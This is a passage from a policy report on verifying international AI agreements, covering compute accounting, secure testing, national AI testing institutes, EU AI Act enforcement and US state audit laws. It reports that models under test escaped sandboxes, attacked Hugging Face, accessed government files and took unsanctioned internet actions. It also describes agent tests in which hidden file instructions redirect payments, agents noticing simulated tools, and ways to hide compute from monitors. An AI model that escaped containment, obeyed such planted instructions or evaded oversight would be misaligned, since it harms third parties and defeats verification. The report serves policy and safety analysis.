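Detectors like these identify the kind of work a site is doing. Compute accounting asks how much it did, by comparing the computing that a site could have done with the jobs that its operator declared. Suppose a site has 50,000 chips, each delivers 4×10¹⁴ FLOP per second in practice, and all of them run for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. The site's total is then:

50,000 × 4×10¹⁴ × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.56×10²⁶ FLOP

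The operator declares jobs totalling 1.2×10²⁶ FLOP, which leaves about 3.6×10²⁵ FLOP, or 23% of the total, unexplained. This equals what 11,400 of the chips would do in the whole 90 days. It is also more than 35 times the 10²⁴ FLOP at which Trager and colleagues suggested licensing might begin, so the verifier cannot ignore it.

But the calculation assumes that the chips never stopped, that the average speed is right, and that the operator counts operations in the same way as the verifier. An honest site could easily break all three assumptions:

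| Innocent explanation | Corrected figure | Gap left |
|---|---|---|
| Chips stood idle 10% of the time | Site total of 1.40×10²⁶ | 14% |
| Average speed was 3.5×10¹⁴ FLOP per second | Site total of 1.36×10²⁶ | 12% |
| Both of these together | Site total of 1.22×10²⁶ | 2% |
| Chips did 1.3 operations for each one declared | Declared work of 1.56×10²⁶ | None |

The last explanation arises because training software often recalculates intermediate results instead of storing them. An operator may count each such calculation once although the chips did it twice. The chips' actual speed is also hard to guess. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that chips achieve anywhere from under 1% to about 90% of their theoretical speed, depending on the job, hardware and software. Crashed runs and jobs too small to declare could also explain part of the gap.

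A violator would offer the same explanations as an honest operator, so the verifier would ask for evidence that distinguishes the two. Repair logs and the scheduling system's records would show when chips stood idle. A short rerun of the declared code would show how fast it runs and how many operations it repeats. If this evidence left a substantial gap unexplained, the verifier could look at power readings for individual racks and interview the people who ran the site. The RAND paper suggests a similar escalation that starts with requests for clarification, moves to focused investigations and more intrusive checks, and ends with a temporary pause of the cluster or partial penalties.

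A verifier could learn only a limited amount from power readings, because the energy a chip uses per operation depends on the kind of calculation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the resulting uncertainty on Nvidia A100 chips. They express the hidden computing that a meter cannot rule out as a ratio to what the machine could do at its theoretical top speed. The worst-case ratio was 1.16, which is above 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. A schedule designed to hide work achieved at least 0.41. When the verifier could also rerun the declared work under matching conditions, and other restrictions applied, the ratio fell to 0.059.

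If these shares applied to the invented site and its chips had a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the site's theoretical maximum would be 3.9×10²⁶ FLOP. A meter alone could miss 1.6×10²⁶ FLOP, more than all the declared jobs used together. With every restriction in place, the meter could miss at most 2.3×10²⁵ FLOP, so it would reveal a violation that filled the whole gap.

### Showing only the agreed fact

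Compute accounting also fails if the declared jobs are fictitious. To check a training job, a verifier can use the copies of the model that developers save during training. It picks a few pairs of consecutive copies at random, reruns the training between them, and sees whether it arrives at the later copy. For a model in use, it can rerun a sample of requests. Reruns of genuine jobs may differ slightly from the originals because chips round numbers and don't always add them in the same order. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that operators can remove these differences fairly easily for models in use. For training, the verifier may have to decide how large a difference is suspicious. Researchers have tested such checks against only a limited range of forgeries.

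Rerunning a job takes the code, data and model that a developer guards most closely. Both 2025 reports therefore propose a small data centre that both sides can trust. A check there could work like this:

1. Both sides examine the machines and agree on what the test may reveal.
2. The developer brings in the model and the records of how it was trained.
3. The machines run the test while the verifier's staff guard against tampering.
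4. The developer's staff control everything that leaves, and let out only the agreed result.

The result of a test could be a single "pass" or "fail", which is far too little information to contain a model. A verifier that could run thousands of tests might still infer something about the model from the results, so the two sides would also have to limit the number of tests. The verifier can keep its questions secret to stop the developer from preparing the model for them.

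States still have to build such a data centre, but some commercial chips already implement part of the idea. Confidential computing lets several parties put encrypted data into a chip that will run only a program they have approved, and the chip then signs the result. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have released or announced versions. Britain's AI Security Institute has used the technology in a pilot to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The pilot shows that a government institute and a willing company can work this way, but it is weak evidence that rival governments could, because their engineers would have far more reason to attack the chips.

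Zero-knowledge proofs offer a mathematical alternative, in which one party proves that a statement is true without revealing anything else. But Kimpson and colleagues cite a 2026 result that a "hollow" model can, with little computation, pass some proofs meant to show that inference took place.

All these methods can show that an agreed test ran on the agreed model, but they can't make a poor test informative. Scher and Thiergart warn that evaluation science is still at an early stage. The verifier must also confirm that the model it tested is the one the developer releases, for example by comparing their digital fingerprints.

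### Six layers, and the people in them

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* combines the methods into six layers: security features in the chips, network taps, power and other physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Each layer should cover all four claims, so that a violator who defeats one layer still faces the others. The paper calls the layers "largely independent", but some share parts. For instance, secured computers would analyse the data from both network taps and power sensors, so a flaw in those computers could defeat both layers.

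The layers that rely on people need no new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. Under the paper's scheme, relevant employees would regularly visit an office that the verifier controls. If all visits were equally long, the employer could not tell who had reported something. Employees could also read the declarations about their own work and say whether they were true.

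This works better when more people know of a violation. Suppose each person who knows has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report is then 64% if 50 people know and 18% if 10 people know. A government can lower that chance further by involving only a few loyal people, and a company can lower it by automating more of its research.

The paper also draws on 18 interviews with experts in fields such as computer security, hardware, machine learning and international relations. Their most useful comments are about hardware. One said that security researchers had broken every dedicated security module they could get hold of. Another said it was very hard to persuade chip companies to give up performance for security. These comments support the paper's view that a chip's reports about itself cannot yet be trusted.

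Other interviewees gave reasons to expect witnesses. Someone with manufacturing experience said that changing an existing chip design requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail. An academic estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, few enough for a verifier to contact most of the people whose help a violator might need. The interviewees are anonymous and were giving opinions, so their comments are weak evidence of how often any layer would catch a violation.

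### Dividing the work between levels

The technical literature mostly leaves open who should carry out these checks. The RAND paper examines methods but does not assign them to organisations. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements but excludes work on institutional design. Much of the division of this work follows from who can get access.

A national verifier can use its legal powers to do most of the on-site work, including counting chips, installing meters, reading repair logs and protecting employees who share information. At the hypothetical site, it would handle nearly all the questions about the 23% gap.

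A regional or foreign verifier could check that work without learning the developer's secrets. The operator would send it a digital fingerprint of every job record. The fingerprint does not reveal the record, but it stops matching if someone later alters the record. The regional or foreign verifier would choose some fingerprints at random, and the national verifier would rerun those jobs in the secure data centre and report whether they matched. The national verifier could still lie, so foreign staff would need to inspect the secure machines and take apart a sample of the sensors. The RAND paper also suggests that a national verification office could hire citizens of third countries to conduct interviews.

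A global body would mainly have to pool chip records. Suppose manufacturers report selling 1,000,000 chips to three countries, whose registers list a total of 940,000. The 60,000 missing chips are more than the invented site holds. Each register may look complete by itself, so the shortfall becomes visible only when someone compares the registers with sales, exports and scrapped stock. The global body would also need to keep common sensor designs and counting rules, or the same gap could be measured as 23% in one country and 5% in another. It would not need anyone's model or job records, but it would still depend on governments for intelligence, because international agencies lack the spying capabilities of large states.

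### Why compute limits say less over time

More efficient algorithms weaken any compute limit, as they would the IAIO's licensing threshold. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability halves every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train now would take 1.25×10²⁵ in three years. The 3.6×10²⁵ FLOP missing from the invented site's accounts is about a third of what that model needs today, but in three years it would be enough to train nearly three of them. The verifier would have to make its accounts eight times as precise to keep the same assurance.

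Lowering the limit would bring many more sites under inspection. Scher and Thiergart warn that clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips could together carry out a large training run, so verifiers may have to watch fairly small data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that verification probably cannot keep a given capability out of reach forever. Verification could instead focus on the newest models and give governments time to prepare defences before their capabilities spread.

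The growing use of computation to run models causes a different problem. A developer can get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer, which adds nothing to the training total. It can also use one model to produce training material for the next. One of Scher and Thiergart's more promising ideas is to restrict data flow in and out of groups of, say, 128 chips, so that the chips can answer requests but can't usefully join a large training run. This would help enforce a limit on training, but it deliberately doesn't limit the computation used to run models.

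To enforce a rule on inference, a verifier would need to know which model is running and sometimes what people ask it, which could expose medical records or government secrets. The RAND paper suggests keeping only a small random sample of requests, for a few days, in the user's country. This may work for services with millions of users, but a dangerous use may need only a few chips. The paper acknowledges that power sensors would probably miss such a use because its power draw would fall within their margin of error. For these uses, testing the model before release is likely to be more informative than counting its operations.

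## National AI testing institutes as verifiers

Several governments already have institutes that test AI models, sometimes before release. These institutes are the closest thing AI has to verification nodes. Governments appoint and fund them, so they don't need AI companies' money. But most of them cannot require a developer to provide a model, and a bad test result has no automatic consequence.

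### The network and its members

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to link their institutes, and that November they launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network's *Mission Statement* commits them to helping drive "technical alignment" on research, testing and guidance. Jackson's (2024) *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* reports that the launch also brought more than $11 million for research into AI-generated content.

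In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology presented the change as a new focus on the science of measurement. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the American member also takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". China has its own institute but is not a member, and language like this makes it unlikely to join soon.

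Members' budgets and powers vary widely. Britain's AI Security Institute is the best-funded government body of its kind, according to Business Standard. Australia's institute has A$29.9 million for four years. It only gives advice and has no AI law behind it, as the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* explains. The British institute cannot impose decisions on companies either, and it tests models under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Unlike both institutes, the EU's member, the AI Office, also enforces the EU's AI Act.

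Voluntary access has worked well at times. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that the British institute has evaluated more than 30 frontier models. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all. When Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous to release, the institute was the only non-American body with access to it, and it published its evaluation within a week. In such cases the developer wants to know about the faults, but a verifier in a federation would also have to deal with developers that don't want their models' faults found.

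### Three joint tests

The network has published three joint exercises. The institutes ran them to improve their methods and did not use the results to decide whether anyone could release a model. Even so, they are the best available evidence on whether one institute could rely on another's work.

The United States, Britain and Singapore led the first joint testing exercise, a pilot in November 2024. According to Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, the pilot tested Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available Meta model, on three sets of questions. The United States ran a general-knowledge test in 14 languages, and the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. An open model was a sensible choice for a pilot because nobody needed a company's permission, but the exercise therefore did not test cooperation on a closed model.

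For the second exercise, which members presented in Paris in February 2025, Singapore and Japan led a test of safeguards in ten languages. Singapore ran two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, on more than 6,000 translated prompts. An AI model scored the answers, and human reviewers checked the scores. In six languages, the reviewers disagreed with the automated scorer more than 5% of the time, most often in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). In Kiswahili, the two models' results differed by up to 31 percentage points. Some Kiswahili answers began with a disclaimer but then gave part of the harmful instructions. Britain led a separate set of cybersecurity tests.

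The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are models that use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. Nine institutes took part, but the United States did not. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of tests. Singapore led the set on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, while in others the user made an innocent request but the agent opened a file containing a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger.

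The larger of the two agents behaved safely in 33–57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one in 14–35%. The differences between many of the languages could be chance, because each agent attempted the 156 tasks only once in each language. At a pass rate of 46%, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way.

Two other models acted as judges. One disagreed with the human annotators on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%. The judges were usually too lenient. For instance, some passed an agent that had begun a harmful task and then paused to ask the user a question. But people also disagreed about the same record, and about whether some tasks were harmful, such as sending a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. So a verifier in country B could have every record from A's test and still reach a different verdict.

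### How two institutes could disagree

The third exercise's cybersecurity tests came closest to a direct comparison between institutes. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the same two open models on 119 hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each puzzle and common baseline settings, then changed one setting at a time. Seah and colleagues pool the runs instead of comparing success rates by institute, so the exercise cannot show how closely the three would have agreed, though it does show several possible sources of disagreement.

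Test results can depend on the number of attempts. On the easier set of 79 puzzles, one model solved 57% of the puzzles in some attempts but not others, and the other model was inconsistent on 49%. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of completing a dangerous task each time it tries. An institute that runs the test once has a 20% chance of seeing it succeed, while one that runs it ten times has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, chance of seeing at least one success. The two institutes could both report honestly on whether the model "can" do the task and usually contradict each other.

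Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, can also change test results. Raising it made one model significantly worse and had no clear effect on the other, probably because the second model had further settings that limited its choice of words. Two institutes that used different temperatures could therefore disagree about how much the models differed in performance. Changing the instructions to the agent or removing one of its tools made no significant difference. The choice of puzzles mattered most, so an agreement to accept "a cybersecurity test" would need to name the test to be useful.

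Members also differ in what they can do for themselves. Adan and colleagues worked through the published records and counted the exercises in which each institute led a part or ran the models:

| Member | Exercises it led, alone or jointly | Exercises in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 |
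| France | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 |

For the third exercise, Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks and the tools for them, but Singapore ran the tasks and supplied the scoring method. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, which are languages of countries that had little or no part in running the tests. Adan and colleagues point out that the records cannot show whether this division of work caused the errors. The records also cannot show whether Canada and Kenya lacked the means to run models or simply agreed to do other work, and the reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's. Either way, a member that has never run a test will find it hard to check another member's.

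### Agreement on method

After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network's members published eight points of consensus on common practices, which the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. The members agreed that evaluators should state a test's purpose before designing it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, report uncertainty, check records of the model's behaviour for errors, and consider different languages and cultures.

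More detailed guidance followed in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it covers how to choose tests, settings and scoring rules, which logs to keep, and how to get a model's best performance. That would help with the problems of attempts and temperature. The guidance is for outside evaluators in general, and the members plan further work on agents.

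None of this sets a pass mark, so two governments could still judge the same result differently. No member appears to have formally agreed to accept another's results.

Members also have not settled how much to share with each other. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, but would withhold test material on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber dangers because it could help attackers or leak into developers' training data. This is reasonable, but these are the tests that other countries most need to check. Foreign staff could rerun them without removing the questions from the site, using a secure data centre like those researchers have proposed for compute agreements.

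### The British access dispute

An institute can't apply a shared testing method to a model it can't access. In September 2026 the British institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute did not have Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. De Zoete said the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

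Later that month, Politico reported that the American request to hold back new models came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. Mint quotes an American official as saying "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. The news came out the same week Prime Minister Burnham was in New York to promote the institute's role in global AI safety, which he also wants to pursue through Britain's presidency of the G20.

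The request is an obvious explanation for the missing model, but it may not be the whole one. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave the institute no reason, and the company had restricted Mythos 5.1 to American organisations. It is unclear how long the policy had existed. The institute's early access to Astra could mean that the policy was new, that officials applied it unevenly, or that the American review of Astra was already complete.

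The Telegraph reported the White House's reversal on 11 October, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the next day that the institute was testing the latest models. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so it remained unclear whether the institute was also testing Mythos 5.1. Ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access to any model other than Mythos 5.1. Narayan had lobbied for the reversal and credited a recent summit with King Charles for helping to secure it, as NDTV Profit reported.

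If access depends on a minister's lobbying and a meeting with the king, most countries cannot rely on getting it. Britain has the best-funded institute, a head start of several years, and a close intelligence partnership with the United States. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, told CEPA that its partnership with the US government was "very robust". A verifier in Kenya or Brazil would have much less to bargain with.

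The institute needs the developer to share a model and the developer's government to allow it. A British law could address a developer's refusal by making a test a condition of selling the model in Britain. It could not overcome an American order against sharing, because the company would obey the order and sell in Britain later or not at all. The law would also have little effect on Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering to British customers. An institute that has lost early access can still open an account and test a generally available model from the day of release, but it has no way to test a restricted one.

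Washington said it wanted time to secure American systems before the models went to partners. This reason had some merit, because a model that is good at finding software flaws gives a head start to whoever has it first. Britain benefits from early access in the same way. Narayan said that two government pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. A national institute may therefore want a model for its own country's defence as well as for verification, and the government that controls the model will consider both uses when deciding whom to trust. A federation could reduce this problem by agreeing a time limit in advance. The home state might have 30 days to review a model and protect its systems, after which it would have to give a named foreign verifier access or explain its refusal to the other members.

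### When a test causes harm

An institute with full access can still create risks through its testing. Evaluators find out whether an agent can break into computers by letting it try, usually in a closed environment. If the environment has a gap, the agent may reach real systems. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped from such an environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website.

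In July 2026, models under test at the British government's institute also took 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet, spread over 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). At that rate, a series of 30 independent runs would have a 92% chance of including at least one such action. Tests with the contractor Irregular also led to breaches, so hiring a specialist firm does not remove the risk.

Imitation tools are the safest remedy, but they make the test less informative. In the network's third exercise, all the tools for the fraud and leakage tasks were imitations, so agents could not transfer any real money. Seah and colleagues found that some agents noticed, with at least two such cases for one model and five for the other in the English tests. One agent created a false identity, as instructed, and added that people should use such simulations responsibly. An evaluator cannot tell from this whether the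 agent would have refused if it had believed the task was real. More realistic tools or a real internet connection would reduce this problem, but a real connection would also let an agent do damage.

A federation would increase these risks because more institutes would run more tests, and each would need a secure place to keep the model. It would have to set a minimum standard for containment and check that members meet it. It would also need a rule for reporting incidents that cross borders. If a model that A's institute is testing breaks into a hospital's computers in C, someone has to tell C quickly, even though the news would embarrass A. A White House task force said in October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Institutes that test models should have the same duty.

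### Building out the network

Proposals to give the network a larger role date from its founding. In *Safer together* (2024), The Future Society suggested that members specialise, recognise each other's evaluations, and set up a secretariat. The secretariat could rotate among members, stay in one country, or sit inside a body such as the OECD. Rotation spreads influence but disrupts long-term work, while a permanent host may favour its own priorities. An international organisation would have more legitimacy, but would probably be slower and find it harder to work with companies.

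Specialisation would make good use of scarce experts. One institute could concentrate on biology and another on cybersecurity, and each would see enough models to become good at its subject. But The Future Society warns that members could depend too heavily on partners that may later stop cooperating. The United States did not take part in the third exercise, and if it had been the network's only specialist in agents, the exercise might not have gone ahead. Specialisation also means that only one institute looks for each danger, which loses the main advantage of having several institutes. Assigning two institutes to each subject would be a reasonable compromise.

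Members could start by accepting each other's results on particular tests, since the joint exercises provide too little evidence of each other's accuracy to justify accepting all results. Two institutes could score the same 200 records, some with known failures, without seeing each other's scores. If the scores agreed closely enough, each institute could accept the other's results on that test for a fixed period. Laboratories that analyse samples for the chemical weapons treaty must pass proficiency tests based on a similar principle.

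Adan and colleagues also propose that every participant lead at least one part of an exercise, get direct access to the model, and have the right to publish separately and keep using the tools it helped to build. They would put the terms of access in writing for several years and check automated scorers in every language. They argue for these changes partly on grounds of fairness, but the changes would also help verification, because one institute can contest another's finding only if it can rerun the test.

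Countries without large AI developers could have a particular role as verifiers. The Lowy Institute argues that Australia would be credible because it has no frontier company to protect and no frontier programme that could benefit from a rival's secrets. Australia also has experience with treaties, including an office in Canberra that handles nuclear and chemical commitments. The institute concedes that Beijing would not see an American ally as neutral, and proposes that Australia contribute to a multilateral body instead of acting as the sole verifier.

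The British dispute points to a weakness in this argument. Britain has no major AI developer either, and this did not protect its access. A country without frontier companies has fewer conflicts of interest, but it also has nothing to withhold in return when another government blocks access.

Australia could partly avoid this by working on checks that do not require access to the model. The Lowy Institute recommends a research programme on methods such as power monitoring, with trials in some of Australia's 160 data centres. Researchers could install meters there with the operators' permission, without asking Washington or a foreign developer for a model. The results would be useful to every country that might later rely on power monitoring. However, the Australian government would have to put someone in charge of the trials, because its treaty office has no responsibility for AI and its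 AI institute has no explicit mandate for verification.

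## Divided oversight in the European Union and the United States

Most national AI institutes have to ask developers for access to their models, but the European Union's AI Office, a department of the European Commission, can demand it. The office can do this because the AI Act of 2024 gives the Commission sole power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. National authorities enforce most of the other rules. The United States has no comparable federal law, so states have started writing their own laws, some of which rely on private auditors.

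### One model under the AI Act

The Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose an American developer trains a model with 5×10²⁵ FLOP and wants to sell it in Europe:

1. The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold.
2. It tests the model, reduces the risks it finds, protects the model from theft and reports serious incidents. It can follow a code of practice from 2025 to show that it does all this. The code generally expects developers to bring in outside evaluators, with exceptions.
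3. It releases the model without waiting for anyone's approval.
4. The AI Office may ask for documents. If these are not enough, it may test the model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can demand access to the source code.
5. A scientific panel of independent experts may send the Commission an alert about a model it considers dangerous.
6. The Commission may require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice.

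Member states have little say in this process. Each sends one representative to the AI Board, which advises the Commission and coordinates national authorities but cannot overrule the Commission on a model. A national authority worried about a model can ask the Commission to act.

Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market when the duties began into compliance. The Commission does not appear to have fined any developer under the Act so far. In January 2026, after people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real people, the Commission opened an investigation under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms. That law applied because Grok was part of the social network X. It would probably not have covered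 the same model sold only to other businesses.

### One product under the AI Act

The Act divides the work differently for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Makers mostly assess their own systems, and national authorities can check them later. Remote face recognition is one of the few uses for which the Act may require an outside certifier, called a notified body. These bodies are usually private companies, and a member state approves each one.

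Suppose a Spanish company makes a system that recognises banned supporters at football grounds. If official European standards cover all the requirements and the company follows them, it may check its own compliance. Otherwise it must hire a notified body, which it can choose from any member state. If it picks a German one, Germany will already have checked that the body is competent and independent, and the Commission and the other states will have had up to two months to object to its approval.

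The company pays the notified body to examine its documents and quality controls. The notified body can see the training data and, if all other checks prove insufficient, the model's parameters. Its certificate is valid throughout the EU for up to four years.

Italy's authority can still act if the system keeps picking out the wrong people in Milan. It can order the company to fix the system or take it off the Italian market, and it must tell the Commission and the other states. If none of them objects within three months, the other states must restrict the system too. If one does object, the Commission decides whether Italy's action was justified. The Commission can also investigate the German notified body and withdraw its approval if Germany fails to act.

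On paper this is the most complete federation that exists for AI, because states must accept each other's certificates but can contest them, but it is not yet working. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for systems like the Spanish company's to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws to 2 August 2028. The official standards were late, and most member states had missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming their national authorities. Spain had set up a new agency for AI, while Ireland spread the work over 15 existing bodies. Naming an authority also does not give it the staff it needs, which for the Italian authority in the example would include people who can test face recognition.

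### When one country's regulator leads

The Commission's sole power over models avoids a problem the EU has had with data protection. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European office leads the company's cross-border cases. Many large American technology companies have that office in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads their cases for the whole EU.

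The lead regulator investigates and sends a draft decision to the others concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they can't agree, a board of all the national regulators settles the dispute by vote, and its decision binds the lead regulator. In three cases against companies owned by Meta, the board's decisions led to much larger fines than Ireland had proposed:

| Case | Ireland's proposed fine | Final fine | Time taken |
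|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp's privacy notices | €30–50 million | €225 million (2021) | 2 years 9 months |
| Facebook's personalised advertising | €28–36 million | €210 million (2023) | 4 years 7 months |
| Facebook's transfers of data to the United States | None | €1.2 billion (2023) | 2 years 9 months |

Most cross-border cases never reach a vote, so the table shows how far regulators can disagree about the same evidence, but not how often they do. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, counted 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland as unresolved. Ireland, a small country, was paying for investigations that protected people in 30 countries, and it also had jobs and tax revenue at stake.

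The board corrected the fines, but it could act only after Ireland had finished its draft, and it had no good remedy for a slow regulator. A regulation adopted in 2025 limits most such investigations to 15 months, with up to 12 more for complex ones, and will apply from April 2027. A federation of AI verifiers would need deadlines from the start, because a developer may replace its model several times in the 2 years and 9 months the WhatsApp case took.

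Central enforcement has its own weakness because a foreign government needs to pressure only one body. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. The Commission would impose any fine on an American AI developer, and it also negotiates trade for the whole EU. Under the GDPR, a national regulator can object to a lenient draft decision and force a vote, but the AI Board cannot do this for decisions about AI models.

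### The breast implants that a certifier approved

The AI Act relies on notified bodies despite a well-known failure. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants with a certificate from the German notified body TÜV Rheinland. The certificate was valid across the EU. For years PIP filled many implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel in its approved design. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then several hundred thousand women worldwide had PIP implants.

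TÜV Rheinland visited the breast implant maker PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit, which gave PIP time to hide the industrial silicone. TÜV didn't test any implants or check PIP's business records, which could have shown that the company was buying too little of the approved gel. The rules at the time did not clearly require TÜV to do either. In 2017 the Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence of a problem. A certifier that looked less closely was therefore less likely to find evidence that would oblige it to act. French and German courts disagreed about whether TÜV owed compensation to the women who had received the implants.

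A data centre's compute accounts could expose the same kind of gap that PIP's purchase records could have exposed. An AI certifier would repeat TÜV's mistake if it examined only the model and documents that a developer chose to show.

The EU changed its rules for medical devices after the scandal. Notified bodies must now make unannounced visits at least once every five years, and experts from the Commission and other member states help assess the notified bodies. A manufacturer cannot apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment. When it applies to one, it must disclose any earlier application that it withdrew or that another body refused. These application rules make it harder for manufacturers to shop around for a lenient certifier.

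Fewer notified bodies also qualified under the stricter rules, so manufacturers waited longer for certificates. In 2023 the EU extended its deadlines to 2027 and 2028 to keep existing devices on the market. A similar shortage could easily occur in AI, where competent certifiers are scarcer. The AI Act requires notified bodies to carry out periodic audits but does not expressly require any of these audits to be unannounced, although national authorities can make surprise inspections.

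### Illinois requires an audit

In the United States, Illinois has gone furthest towards requiring outside checks. Its governor signed a frontier AI law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state law of its kind, after those of California and New York, and the only one to require an independent audit.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations to hire a third-party auditor every year from 1 January 2028. A model trained with 5×10²⁵ operations would therefore fall under the EU's strictest rules without triggering an audit in Illinois. The auditor must have relevant experience, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the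 result. But the state does not license auditors, approve the developer's choice or stop the developer from hiring a different auditor the next year.

The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law's safety rules, most of which concern a "frontier AI framework" that the developer writes itself. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to adding extra safeguards once a model scores 50% on a test of biological knowledge. The auditor can check whether the developer ran the test and added the safeguards at 50%. The law does not require the auditor to judge whether 50% is too high or to retest the model. A developer could therefore pass the audit by carefully following a weak framework.

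The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of documents that the developer has published with redactions. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. These limits protect secrets, but an auditor with few notes will find it hard to defend a finding that the developer disputes.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency. The developer must keep the full report, but the law gives neither office an express right to read it. An attorney general who sued the developer could presumably get the full report through the court. Another state that wanted to rely on the audit would usually have only the redacted copy.

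The Illinois attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover, the first penalty is at most 0.005% of turnover, while the EU could fine it 3%, or $600 million. Such a company would not change a profitable model to avoid the Illinois penalty, but it might do so to avoid a published report of "material deviations" that customers, insurers and people suing the company could read. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that OpenAI endorsed the bill, so at least one large developer thought it could accept the cost.

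### California regulates the auditors

Two California laws signed on 9 September 2026 regulate auditors but do not require AI developers to hire them. Under SB 813 (enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026), the state's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria and the procedures for suspending or ending a designation. Grounds to consider include conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports and poor cybersecurity.

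An applicant proposes its own tests and methods. Once designated, it reports every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and funding, but the law does not require it to report individual companies' results. Companies may pay it market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the scheme voluntary and flexible.

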